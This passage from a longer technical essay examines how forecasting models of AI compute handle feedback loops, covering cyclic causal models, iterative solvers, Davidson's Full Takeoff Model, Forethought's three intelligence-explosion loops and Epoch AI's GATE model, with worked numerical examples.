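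Dynamic can also run in reverse, starting from a known final value and calculating each period from later ones. This suits problems such as finding the best path to a fixed end. But chip purchases depend on both the past, through installed capacity, and the future, through expected revenue. Analytica's documentation describes loops with both directions as unusual and shows why with a two-variable example. With four periods, the first value of X depends on the last value of Y, which in turn depends on the first value of X, so the calculation is circular. With five periods, the same equations lead back to a fixed starting value and the model runs.

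The usual workaround replaces expected revenue with a known value, such as last year's revenue. Suppose an AI company spends 40% of the revenue it expects next year on compute, and next year's revenue will be $50 billion plus half of that spending. If the company forecasts correctly, it spends $25 billion and earns $62.5 billion. If the model instead uses last year's revenue of $30 billion as the forecast, the company spends only $12 billion and earns $56 billion. Such a model also can't account for news that hasn't yet affected revenue. If a government announced today that it would restrict AI sales in three years, investors would react at once, but spending in the model wouldn't change until revenue fell. Models that solve for investment and growth together are designed to handle this kind of forward-looking investment.

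### One node for the whole loop

Merging the nodes in a loop into one node handles prices that settle within the year. In the worked example, a single "hardware market" node could take the two outside pushes and the elasticities as inputs, solve the three equations, and output budget growth of 0.44, price decline of 0.36 and compute growth of 0.80, which would keep the loop inside that node. This works for any graph. If a modeller merges each group of nodes that can all reach each other along the arrows, the resulting graph has no cycles, because any two groups that could reach each other would already have been merged.

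A Bayesian network still needs a probability distribution for the merged node given its parents. The modeller gets one by drawing values for the outside influences and elasticities and solving the equations for each draw. Experts have to estimate how strongly price and budget respond to each other. This is less familiar than estimating the probability of a high price given a high budget, as they would if the nodes were separate.

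The theory of causal models with cycles explains when a modeller can legitimately keep an acyclic model and add feedback indirectly. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) studies models in which an equation gives each quantity as a function of its causes and random disturbances. Such a model always has exactly one solution for each set of disturbances if it has no cycles, but may have none or several if it does. The paper shows that if part of a model has a unique output for every possible input, a modeller can treat that part as a "black box" by removing its internal quantities, and still get the right answers about interventions on the quantities that remain.

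That guarantee does not cover interventions on quantities inside the node. Suppose a regulator limits budget growth to 0.20 a year in the worked example. The revenue loop stops working but the learning loop continues, so compute grows by 0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.50. A modeller can find this answer by replacing the budget equation if the node keeps its three equations, but not if it stores only the result that compute growth is twice the total outside push.

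Bongers and colleagues also warn that a model with a unique solution can lose it after an intervention. To see how this could happen with chips, suppose the revenue loop has a strength of 1 and the scarcity loop a strength of −0.5, with no learning loop. Compute growth is 0.40 + 0.5 × compute growth, or 0.80 as before. Now a government fixes the path of chip prices so that they fall by 0.20 a year regardless of demand. Scarcity no longer restrains purchases, and the equation becomes:

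compute growth = 0.40 + compute growth

No number satisfies this, so growth can't settle at a constant rate. With a one-year lag, it would rise by 0.40 every year, to 0.80, 1.20, 1.60 and so on, until some limit that the equations leave out stopped it. A merged node that assumes growth has settled is therefore the wrong tool.

A merged node can also hide the process that a forecaster most wants to examine. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes a disaster caused by AI that repeatedly improves itself. Self-improvement is a loop, but the paper's diagram has no cycle, only single yes-or-no conditions, including whether such a takeoff is possible and whether people create the AI that starts it. This is reasonable for a model meant to find the conditions for catastrophe and the interventions that might prevent it, but it can't show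 how long the process would take or how much faster it would go with cheaper chips.

The same difficulty would arise if MTAIR merged every quantity in the revenue, output, learning and scarcity loops. Capability, revenue, budgets, prices, compute and GDP would end up in one node, and that node would itself be a cyclic model inside an acyclic one. Merging is most useful for a small, fast loop, such as the one between purchases and prices.

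### Running the model until it settles

Running the model repeatedly can find the same solution without combining the nodes. In the worked example, compute grows by 0.40 when the loops are cut. Recalculating budgets and prices from that figure gives compute growth of 0.60, and recalculating them from 0.60 gives 0.70. The process repeats until the result hardly changes.

The lagged version produces the same numbers for successive years, but here they are successive guesses about one year, and only the last is meaningful. Plotting the guesses as a forecast would show a delay that isn't in the model.

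Analytica's *Iterate* function does this, and its documentation uses a market price as the example. The program guesses a price, calculates supply and demand, adjusts the price, and repeats until the price changes by less than 0.01 or it has made 50 attempts. The worked example stops after six reruns at 0.794, close to the exact answer of 0.80. If two variables need adjusting, the documentation recommends listing them in one "state" variable, which again merges variables, on a small scale.

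Rerunning is particularly useful when different teams have built the parts, for example if one has a model of AI budgets and another has a model of chip supply. HELICS, a system for linking separate simulations, has them exchange results at each time step until the results agree. If one team had put both parts into a single program, an ordinary equation solver would have access to all the quantities and could solve for them directly.

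The guesses do not always settle. Suppose scarcity is the only loop and has a strength of −1.5. The equations have a sensible solution, 0.40 ÷ 2.5 = 0.16, but the guesses start at 0.40 and move further from it each time, to −0.20, 0.70 and −0.65. Moving only halfway to each new value fixes this, giving guesses of 0.10, 0.175 and 0.156. The problem is worse for a reinforcing loop with a strength of 1.2. The guesses grow without limit, while the formula gives 0.40 ÷ (1 − 1.2) = −2.0, which would mean that strong positive feedback makes compute collapse. Analytica's documentation sensibly advises setting a maximum number of attempts unless convergence is certain. If the guesses fail to converge, a forecaster should also treat that as information about the loop, and not just raise the maximum.

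When inputs are uncertain, the modeller has to solve the model separately for each random draw. Suppose the total loop strength is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Growth is then either 0.50 or 2.0, with an average of 1.25. If the modeller instead reruns the model using the average strength of 0.5, growth settles at 0.80, which matches neither possible outcome nor their average.

Iterate and Dynamic can also be combined. If the two functions depend on each other, Analytica iterates until the values converge within each period, then moves to the next. This suits MTAIR's missing hardware loops, since purchases and prices could converge within the year while revenue and learning affected the following year. With the numbers above, compute growth would be 0.46 in the first year and 0.499 in the fifth, and compute would increase 11 times in total. The combination can represent every hardware loop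 the project named except forward-looking investment, and it needs no new software.

### Trends that already contain the loop

A forecaster may object that modeling the feedback explicitly is unnecessary. If companies have been reinvesting revenue and chip makers have been learning from experience for years, the recorded growth in compute already includes the effects of both. Extrapolating that growth then accounts for the feedback without an estimate of any elasticity.

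In the worked example, extending the observed trend gives the right forecast as long as nothing changes. A forecaster who observes growth of 0.80 and extends it for five years predicts a 55-fold increase in compute, as the full equations do. However, the trend must come from a period when the feedback had already settled. With a one-year lag, a forecaster who measured growth of 0.60 in the first year would predict a 20-fold increase over the five years, but compute would increase 37-fold.

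Suppose investors lose some enthusiasm and the outside push to budgets halves, from 0.20 to 0.10. The correct forecast is then (0.10 + 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.60. Subtracting the 0.10 drop from the trend gives 0.70, which is too high because lower spending also reduces revenue and slows the fall in chip prices. Over five years, compute grows 20-fold at 0.60, compared with 33-fold at 0.70.

If the feedback takes a year, checking the forecast after twelve months would not reveal the mistake. Growth would match the forecast of 0.70 in the first year after the change, then fall to 0.65, 0.625 and so on towards 0.60.

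*Structure Learning in Causal Cyclic Networks* (Itani, Ohannessian and colleagues, 2010) makes the general point that when quantities affect each other, an acyclic model can match how often their values occur together and still wrongly predict what happens when someone changes one of them.

The reduced-form defence is therefore reasonable for a forecast that assumes present conditions will continue, but weak for questions about a funding slump, a tax on chips or a limit on training runs. Forecasts of human-level AI partly depend on such questions, since few people expect conditions to stay the same for decades. A trend is still a useful check on a model with explicit loops, which should reproduce recent growth.

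It must not do so by starting from that growth and adding the loops on top. Suppose a modeller observes budget growth of 0.44 and price decline of 0.36, enters them as the outside pushes, and then adds feedback with a total strength of 0.5. The model gives growth of 0.80 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.60 a year. That is an increase of about 3,000 times in five years instead of 55, because the observed figures already included the effect of the loops. To avoid counting it twice, the modeller has to remove the feedback before adding it:

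outside push = observed growth × (1 − loop strength)

This gives 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40, the correct starting point.

The same error can occur with real figures. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year, which is a growth rate of 1.61 in natural-log units. If the loop strength were 0.5, half of that rate would come from feedback, and the outside push alone would multiply compute by about 2.2 a year. A modeller who added the loop to the full trend would count the feedback twice and forecast 25-fold growth a year. Cotra's spending path has a milder version of the problem, since her judgement about 2040 already allowed for AI companies becoming a larger part of the economy. Anyone who adds a revenue loop to her path should first lower the path.

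The correction also means that a forecaster can't treat the outside push and the loop strength as separate unknowns. If observed growth is 0.80, a loop strength of 0.2 implies an outside push of 0.64, and a strength of 0.8 implies 0.16. Both pairs give the same forecast if nothing changes, but an intervention that takes 0.10 from the outside push lowers growth by 0.125 in the weak-loop case and by 0.50 in the strong-loop case. The forecaster can't tell from past growth alone which case is correct.

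### A boom as a single node

A scenario node represents how certain inputs tend to move together. MTAIR already has something similar for budgets, where a race between companies or governments raises spending. A broader "AI boom" node could have arrows to budget growth, chip prices and GDP growth. All the arrows point away from the scenario node, so there is no cycle.

Suppose a boom has a probability of one half. In a boom, budgets grow by 0.44 a year and prices fall by 0.36; without one, both figures are 0.20. Compute then increases either 55 times or 7 times in five years, with equal probability. If the model drew budget growth and price decline independently, each of these outcomes would have a probability of only one quarter, and the other half would go to combinations such as fast-growing budgets with slow-falling prices. Compute's average annual growth rate is 0.60 in both versions,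 but linking the two variables through a scenario node doubles the probability of the extremes. This matters when forecasting whether compute will pass a high threshold by a certain date.

*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes AMTAIR, a program that uses language models to turn written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks. Meyer recommends a similar method for correlated risks, in which the modeller adds a node for a hidden cause that two factors share. The *Discussion* chapter gives the example of a node for AI research culture, which affects both progress in capabilities and investment in safety.

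A scenario node reproduces the correlation between budget growth and price decline, but it gets the response to a budget limit wrong because it represents a hidden common cause rather than mutual influence. If budget growth in the boom scenario is limited to 0.20 a year, the price decline stays at 0.36, because in the model both result from the boom and neither affects the other. Compute growth therefore falls to 0.56. The full equations give 0.50, since smaller purchases also mean less learning.

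Meyer considers the objection that Bayesian networks lose feedback loops, and replies that a formal model at least makes its simplifications visible, that modellers can refine it later, and that other tools such as system dynamics can cover what it misses. This is a fair defence of writing a model down, but a weaker defence of leaving out a particular loop once its effect looks large. Meyer also wants the program to detect circular arguments and report them as structural errors. An accurate account of the revenue loop, in which compute leads to revenue and revenue leads to compute, has the same circular structure, so the program would flag it as an error unless it accounts for the delay between them.

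## The case for simulating the loops year by year

Adding one lagged arrow to an acyclic model is easy, but modeling several loops that affect each other requires equations for the whole system. The best-known attempt is the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson published in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) while he worked at Open Philanthropy. It extends Cotra's forecast by letting AI do some of the research that improves chips and algorithms. The model uses time slicing on a large scale, calculating each time step from the results of the step before.

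Davidson asks how long takeoff would last, which he defines as the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He weights tasks by what people earned for them in 2020. AI "could automate" a task if organisations could profitably make the change within a year, whether or not they have done so, and if there is enough compute to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson values 20% of cognitive tasks at about $10 trillion a year, because world output is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for labour.

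### From compute to automated tasks

The model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run as Cotra did, but Davidson calls algorithmic efficiency "software". In his best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks once a training run reaches 10³² effective FLOP, and all of them at 10³⁶. He calls this 10,000-fold difference the effective FLOP gap and thinks it could be anywhere from tenfold to 100-million-fold.

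The full-length *Takeoff speeds report* bases this range on several rough comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from doing 20% of language tasks to doing all of them, which suggests a gap of about 100,000. In the board game Go, a factor of 10 to 1,000 separates an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Studies of human brain size suggest that a 10% larger brain might add 4.5 IQ points, which he extrapolates to a gap of about 100. None of these comparisons measures how much compute AI needs for different kinds of paid work.

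A wider gap between the compute needed to automate a fifth of the work and the compute needed to automate all of it makes takeoff slower. If the requirement for full automation stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap also brings full automation forward, because AI that can do a fifth of the work needs less compute, so it arrives earlier and has longer to help with research.

### From automated tasks to output and research

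Davidson calculates the effect of automation with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. He uses the type economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. In simplified form, with no machines or buildings, it is:

output = [x × a^ρ + (1 − x) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here x is the share of tasks that AI has automated, a is the amount of AI work on each of those tasks, and h is the amount of human work on each remaining task. The parameter ρ determines how well plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which means scarce work on some tasks holds output back considerably.

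Suppose AI automates half of all tasks and everyone moves to the other half, so human work per remaining task doubles. If AI then does as much work per task as people do, output doubles. If it does ten times as much, output rises to 4.6 times its original level. Even with unlimited AI work, output rises to only 8 times its original level, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks.

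The full model also includes tasks that only machines and equipment can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI on every cognitive task, with no additional equipment, would multiply world output by about 6 and progress in hardware research by about 100. In software research, the compute available for experiments limits the gain.

Research then improves chips and algorithms. Davidson fits a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress depends on cumulative research effort and usually gets harder over time. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative hardware research produces about five doublings of compute per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

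### One time step

Davidson's account and the technical *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* give this order of calculation:

1. Multiply training spending, compute per dollar and software to get the effective compute of the largest run.
2. Find the share of tasks that AI can now automate.
3. Divide capital, labour and effective compute among ordinary production, hardware research and software research.
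4. Calculate the output of each with a CES production function.
5. Use the results to update capital, chips, software and spending for the next step. Labour and general productivity follow paths set from outside.

This worked example uses Davidson's estimates of five doublings for hardware and 1.25 for software, but the other inputs are invented. People's efforts add 10% to cumulative hardware research this year and 25% to cumulative software research, while training spending grows by 25%. Without help from AI, compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.1⁵, or 1.61, and software by 1.25^1.25, or 1.32. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 2.7.

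If AI automates half of the research tasks and only matches people at them, the year's research doubles. The additions become 20% and 50%, compute per dollar grows 2.49 times, software grows 1.66 times, and effective compute grows 5.2 times. The next year starts with more capable AI, which automates a larger share of research and speeds up progress again.

### Five years with automation, twelve without

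| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with no AI automation | 8 |
| Full model with AI automation switched off | 12 |
| Full model with best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 2.9 (10th to 90th percentile: 0.8 to 12.5) |
| Same, with a median training requirement 100,000 times lower | 1.7 (0.5 to 6.1) |
| Davidson's personal estimate | 3 (0.3 to 20) |

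The varied runs give a shorter takeoff than the best-guess scenario for two reasons. They have a smaller median gap, about 2,000 instead of 10,000, and they allow for research being easier to automate than other work. (The technical description gives a median of 3.6 years instead of 2.9, so the decimals mean little.)

Switching off automation has a large effect, adding seven years to the best-guess scenario. But it removes AI's help with software research, hardware research and ordinary production together, so it doesn't show which matters most. Both versions also include the same surge of human investment in AI. Davidson describes the version without automation as a world where developers use their systems only for demonstrations, but investors still respond to what they see. The seven years therefore measure the effect of AI doing work, not the effect of AI revenue paying for chips.

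His comparison with Cotra's forecast separates the two a little better. He attributes about six years of earlier arrival to AI's effects on research and output before full automation, and about two years to faster growth in the share of world output spent on a training run.

The output loop becomes strong only in the last few years before full automation. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time for world output is 21 years, about the same as today. It is 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, and 2.4 years when it is two years away. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high, because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it. On these numbers, MTAIR's decision to leave out AI's effect on GDP would have distorted mainly the last few years before human-level AI.

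Davidson lists seven inputs that affect the length of takeoff. The two with the largest effect are, in order, the compute needed for full automation and the size of the gap. Next come the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, the returns to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. The remaining two are how much unautomated tasks hold research back, and how far more compute at runtime can make up for a smaller training run.

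The code in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* produces such a ranking by changing one input at a time from a conservative to an aggressive value, while keeping the others at their best guesses. No growth rate for spending is among the top seven. This is somewhat reassuring about a model that assumes those rates, but the test covers only the range Davidson thought plausible and can't show what would happen if spending responded to AI's results.

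### Spending follows assumed growth rates

| Link | How the model treats it |
|---|---|
| More effective compute → more tasks automated | calculated at each step |
| Automation → faster chip and software research | calculated at each step |
| Automation → higher world output → more training spending | calculated, for a given share of output |
| More capable AI → larger share of output spent on training | assumed growth rates, with a switch to faster growth |
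| More capable AI → more people and equipment in research | assumed growth rates, with the same switch |
| AI revenue → AI budget | no separate link |
| Demand for chips → price of chips | no link |
| Number of chips made → price of chips | no separate link; compute per dollar depends on research |

The switch is a moment Davidson calls "wake up", when businesses and governments recognise what AI is worth. In his best guess it happens once AI could automate 6% of tasks. Before then, labour and equipment in hardware research grow by about 4% a year, and afterwards by about 17%. Growth in the software research workforce rises from 20% to 25%. World spending on compute doubles about every three years, and the share that goes to the largest training run increases quickly until it reaches a limit. (Davidson describes that increase as a tripling each year but also as a growth rate of 72%, which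 is only a doubling.)

He based the growth in spending on chip makers' recent revenue, the time it takes to build a factory, and the wartime expansion of munitions production. He notes that the money could come from reinvested revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations, but models neither in detail. His spending path therefore includes a judgement about the revenue loop, much as Cotra's did. After wake up, spending in the model would keep growing even if AI products sold badly, and it wouldn't grow any faster if they sold twice as well as expected, unless the extra sales also raised world output.

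The assumed rate has been too low for the recent boom. Spending that doubles every three years grows about 25% a year, but US spending on AI compute grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. The two figures may cover slightly different sets of chips, but that can't fully explain such a large difference.

In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson acknowledges that he did not analyse the scarcity loop, whose strength would depend on how quickly factories could expand. His model therefore includes only some of the two kinds of feedback that MTAIR said it lacked. It includes the effect of AI on output, but it includes the effect of spending on hardware costs only through research that makes chips cheaper.

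### Objections and replies

One reader asked how profit affects investment as AI automates more tasks. Davidson agreed that his model's treatment of this was a significant weakness, and he calls the investment assumptions "hacky" in his report. He suggested that takeoff could be slower if AI firms capture too little of the value they create to pay for training runs much above $5 billion. Epoch AI was by then working on a model that became *GATE* (2025), in which investors consider future profits when choosing how much to spend.

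The same reader doubted that semi-endogenous growth models have enough evidence behind them. Davidson replied that his method matches an ordinary trend forecast if research inputs keep growing at their past rate, and predicts faster progress only if inputs grow faster. This is a good reason to prefer his method to a fixed trend when AI might multiply the amount of research. However, the estimate of five doublings comes from a period in which cumulative hardware research grew slowly, recently by only about 5% a year. The model applies that estimate to years when AI multiplies research many times over, and there is no past data on such rapid growth to check it against.

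In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an expert reviewer objects mainly to how Davidson estimates the effective FLOP gap. Progress within one game or one type of task shows little about the distance between AI's easiest and hardest paid work, because AI can be far better than people at one job and useless at another. Several of Davidson's comparisons also give only lower limits on the gap. If one shows that the gap is at least 100 and another that it is at least 100,000, we should conclude that it is at least 100,000, but Davidson averages such figures. This is a strong objection because the gap is one of the two most important inputs, and correcting the estimate would make the predicted takeoff slower.

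Other criticisms from the reviewer suggest that automation could come sooner than the model predicts. The model multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm gives the same percentage gain at any scale. But in one comparison, the advantage of transformers (the network design behind current language models) over an older design grew as training compute increased. Extending that pattern from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would increase the advantage by a further factor of about 150. The reviewer also objects that the main results leave out the option of smaller training runs with more thinking time. Davidson estimates that including it would bring full automation forward by about five years.

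Delays in deployment are harder to judge. Davidson accounts for them partly by using a smaller gap, and he expects short delays in AI research and chip production because these industries face fewer regulations and fewer wary customers. The reviewer replies that a smaller gap can't represent a delay when growth becomes extremely fast. If every improvement takes at least a month to deploy, progress can't keep accelerating without limit, however small the gap is. Davidson roughly allows for this in his personal estimate by making takeoff about 30% longer in general, while adding 10 percentage points to the chance that it takes less than a year.

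The reviewer also asked for a test against history, such as starting the model in 2012 and comparing its projections for the next ten years with what happened. This would show little about AI that automates research, since AI automated very little research before 2022. But it could have exposed errors in the growth rates for spending and algorithms, which later proved far too low.

### Three loops with different delays

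Davidson's 12-year and 5-year results combine several loops. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates them by the kind of work AI does.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | research at AI developers | about 3 months to train a new system | about 50% | 10¹² times |
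| Chip technology | research at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | many months to adapt factories and make new chips | about 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | building and running factories, including mining and transport | years to build factories | about 80% | 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and developers can collect data on their own work. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on in person. Chip production also needs advanced robots. Each loop continues after the next one begins, so the estimated chance of acceleration rises to 75% for the first two together and 90% for all three. These estimates apply only if AI has fully automated the work and neither regulation nor conflict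 interferes.

A loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output. For software, Forethought uses an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, then at 1.2 each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. At 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

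Delays matter a lot in the accelerating case. Forethought's limit of 10¹² is about 40 doublings. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 11% less time than the one before, all 40 take about four and a half years. But after six doublings, the next would take three months, about as long as training a new system. If no doubling can take less than three months, the total rises to nearly 11 years. This limit is crude, since one new system could bring several doublings and some improvements don't require retraining, but it shows why the reviewer wanted delays in the equations.

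AI already helps with small parts of chip design. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaChip, a system that arranges components on a chip, had helped lay out several generations of Google's AI chips, although other researchers dispute how much better it is than conventional software. In 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve code, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future chip. If such tools did 2% of the tasks in hardware research, the gain in research would be between 2% and 6% under Davidson's simplified formula. Forethought's 65% is for AI that does all of that research, so current tools provide little evidence about whether the loop would accelerate.

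All three of Forethought's loops depend on work that AI does. The revenue loop can operate much earlier than they can, even if people still do all of the chip design.

### Two later simulations

The AI Futures Project's model, published in late 2025, concentrates on the software loop. It first projects effective compute as if only people did the research, and uses that projection to express the trend in METR's time horizons in terms of effective compute instead of calendar years. Extending this trend gives the effective compute needed for an "automated coder". A separate schedule gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do before reaching that level, and a CES formula like Davidson's converts the share into an amount of coding labour. More coding labour speeds up software progress, so the automated coder arrives sooner.

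The supply of chips appears to be an outside input in this model, so higher AI revenue would not increase it. Leaving out the hardware loops is reasonable for a burst of software progress that lasts months, since new chip factories would open too late to affect it. The omission matters more in a forecast that covers many years.

In a simulation from the research organisation RAND, income from AI does pay for more hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies and tracks the leader's advantage in technology, hardware and AI deployment, and in some versions capital. Better technology leads to wider deployment, which improves the technology through experience and brings in the income for hardware. Technology also spreads to the follower, and expanding capital takes time, both of which tend to close the gap.

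In thousands of simulations with different inputs, either the follower catches up or the leader's advantage keeps growing. In an invented example, feedback widens a lead by 10% of its size each year while imitation closes 15% of it, so the lead halves in about 14 years. If feedback widens it by 20% a year instead, the lead doubles in about the same time. A fairly small change in the strength of the feedback therefore reverses the outcome.

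Sytsma finds that reinvested income and experience from deployment can produce lasting dominance even if AI never starts to improve itself rapidly. This supports modeling the revenue and output loops separately from the automation of research. However, the result is about one economy's lead over another, which can widen without growth speeding up in either. Sytsma also assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour, so the model is of little use for studying the years before human-level AI.

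Investment in Sytsma's model comes from income, but the savings rates are exogenous. The share of income saved doesn't rise when people expect AI to increase their incomes, so the model leaves out forward-looking investment.

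## The case for solving investment and growth together

Some economists reject step-by-step rules for AI spending, including fixed savings rates like Sytsma's, because investors act on what they expect. Today's spending depends on the future path of the economy, which depends on today's spending, so a model has to solve for the whole path at once.

Suppose a household earns 100 this year and 100 next year, and each unit it invests now pays back R units next year. On a common assumption about preferences (logarithmic utility, with no discount for waiting), it does best to invest 50 × (1 − 1/R). If R is 1.25, it invests 10. If it learns that R will be 2, it invests 25 immediately, although this year's income hasn't changed. But if it also learns that next year's income will be 200, it invests nothing, because it will already have much more to spend next year. A rule of investing 10% of income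 is optimal only in the first case.

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) applies this reasoning to the world economy. It extends the Ramsey-Cass-Koopmans model, a standard growth model in which people weigh consumption now against consumption later. In GATE, an imaginary decision-maker called the social planner divides all of the world's output between consumption and several kinds of investment to make a typical household as well off as possible over its whole future.

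### From spending to effective compute

GATE has three modules, and the first turns investment into effective compute. The planner can buy chips, pay for hardware research or pay for software research. Hardware efficiency, H, is compute per dollar, counted in FLOP per year, and software efficiency, S, is the factor that turns compute into effective compute. *GATE* gives their growth rates as:

growth rate of H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × (hardware research spending)^λ_H

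growth rate of S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × (software research spending)^λ_S

The θ terms are constants that make the equations match recent efficiency growth, which Epoch AI puts at 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. The software figure now looks low, as later estimates are around 200%. Both λ parameters are 0.14 by default, so doubling research spending raises the growth rate by only about 10%. With ten times the spending, hardware efficiency would grow by 38% a year instead of 27.5%. The φ parameters measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency slows further growth by about 5% for hardware and 20% for software.

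Epoch AI based the returns to hardware research on Davidson's estimate of about five doublings, but GATE measures research in dollars, and part of any extra spending only raises the price of research. With a correction for this, the default values imply that efficiency doubles about 1.8 times for each doubling of annual spending if both grow steadily. Physical limits reduce the returns further, with a default ceiling for H of 100,000 times its 2025 level. The growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to that ceiling on a logarithmic scale, so the first tenfold improvement cuts it by a fifth.

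The stock of physical compute, Q, then changes according to:

change in Q per year = new chips × H − 0.30 × Q

"New chips" here means what the chips would cost at list price, without any premium for fast expansion. The 30% depreciation rate comes mainly from a study of 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which lasted 2.8 years on average before they failed. That is a narrow basis for a worldwide rate, since many of the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. If the 30% is applied once a year, a stock of chips that nobody replenishes shrinks to about a third of its size in three years.

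Effective compute is Q × S, up to a distant limit set by the heat that computers give off. Better software therefore improves every chip already in use, while better hardware affects only new purchases. Golub, an economist whose review Epoch AI published, considers this distinction critical and knew of no earlier economic model that included it.

### What it costs to expand quickly

If the planner wants a lot of compute in a hurry, each unit costs more. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost:

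total cost = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(a × new chips × H ÷ Q + 1)^χ − 1]

The exponent χ determines how steeply the cost rises, and a, measured in years, determines how soon the rise starts to matter. If Q, H and a are 1 and χ is 3, the formula reduces to [(new chips + 1)³ − 1] ÷ 3. Buying chips equal to half the existing stock then costs (1.5³ − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.79, compared with a list price of 0.5. Buying as many chips as the whole stock costs (2³ − 1) ÷ 3, or about 2.33, so doubling the purchase roughly triples the cost.

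| Compute added in a year, as a share of the stock (equals its list price) | Cost with χ = 3, a = 1 | Cost with GATE's defaults, χ = 4, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.67 | 78 |

Under the default settings, costs rise so steeply that when purchases are large compared with the stock, spending ten times as much adds only about 1.8 times as much compute. The two-year timescale comes from a survey of 635 chip factory projects, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from construction to production. The exponent is a judgement. Economists often use 2 for ordinary machines and buildings, and Epoch AI chose a higher value because AI chips depend on specialised equipment and materials that are hard to scale up.

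Recent history suggests that the default is too steep, at least for the expansion so far. US computing capacity more than tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, while the price of a unit of compute apparently fell. GATE's formula implies that compute should cost roughly 20 to 50 times list price when capacity grows this fast, depending on how purchases are spread over the year. Chip makers may have avoided this partly by moving production capacity from other products to AI, which they could not do indefinitely.

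### From compute to tasks, and from tasks to output

The second module calculates which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers the available compute can run. At the start, AI can do 10% of all tasks. That share starts rising at about 10^30.6 FLOP of effective training compute and reaches 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP, a requirement based on Cotra's report. Between these points, each tenfold increase in compute automates about another 15% of all tasks.

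The planner can also let AI think for longer, which can make a training run count as up to 300 times larger. AI can then do a task that needs ten times as much training compute as the largest run so far, but each digital worker on that task takes 100 times as much compute to run.

Tasks also differ enormously in the basic amount of compute AI needs to do them. By default, matching one human worker takes 10¹⁵ FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. The low figure is based on software that reads printed characters, and the high figure on the human brain. Epoch AI assumes that 10²⁸ FLOP a year was available for running AI at the start of 2025, which could run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

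The third module combines human and digital workers into effective labour, using a CES function like Davidson's with ρ set to −0.65. It then calculates output:

output = constant × effective labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

If AI doubles effective labour while capital (ordinary machines and buildings) stays fixed, output rises by 57%. Output doubles only once capital has doubled too. The planner then divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, so the extra output from AI can fund further AI progress.

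### 800 numbers at once

GATE moves in steps of one year. Each year the planner divides output among five uses and compute between training and running AI. The shares in each group must add up to 100%, which leaves five free choices a year.

Epoch AI reports results for 80 years but optimises over 160. A planner with a fixed final year would stop investing as that year approached, because there would be no later years in which to enjoy the returns. The extra 80 years keep most of this distortion out of the reported results, and a longer horizon made almost no difference. A complete plan therefore has five numbers for each of the 160 years, or 800 in total.

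A computer finds the plan by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks:

1. Start with a guess for all 800 numbers.
2. Simulate the economy forward under that plan.
3. Score the plan by adding up the household's welfare in every year, with later years discounted.
4. Work out how a small change in each number would affect the score.
5. Move all the numbers slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeat until the score stops improving.

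Each simulation still runs forward in time, but the search lets later outcomes affect earlier investment. The program raises chip purchases in 2025 if doing so improves consumption in 2040 by enough to outweigh the sacrifice. If a user caps training runs from 2035, investment can fall ten years earlier.

The scoring rule also restrains investment. Epoch AI assumes that an extra dollar is worth only about 37% as much to a household once it is twice as rich, and discounts future welfare by 5% a year. If AI is going to make everyone much richer, giving up consumption now to increase their future wealth further is less attractive.

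Gradient descent can settle on a plan that beats all similar plans but isn't the best one. GATE therefore compares the result with a simpler plan with far fewer free choices. If the simpler plan scores higher, the main search has failed. Epoch AI also advises users who get a strange result to check whether it disappears when they change the inputs slightly.

### A quarter of world output

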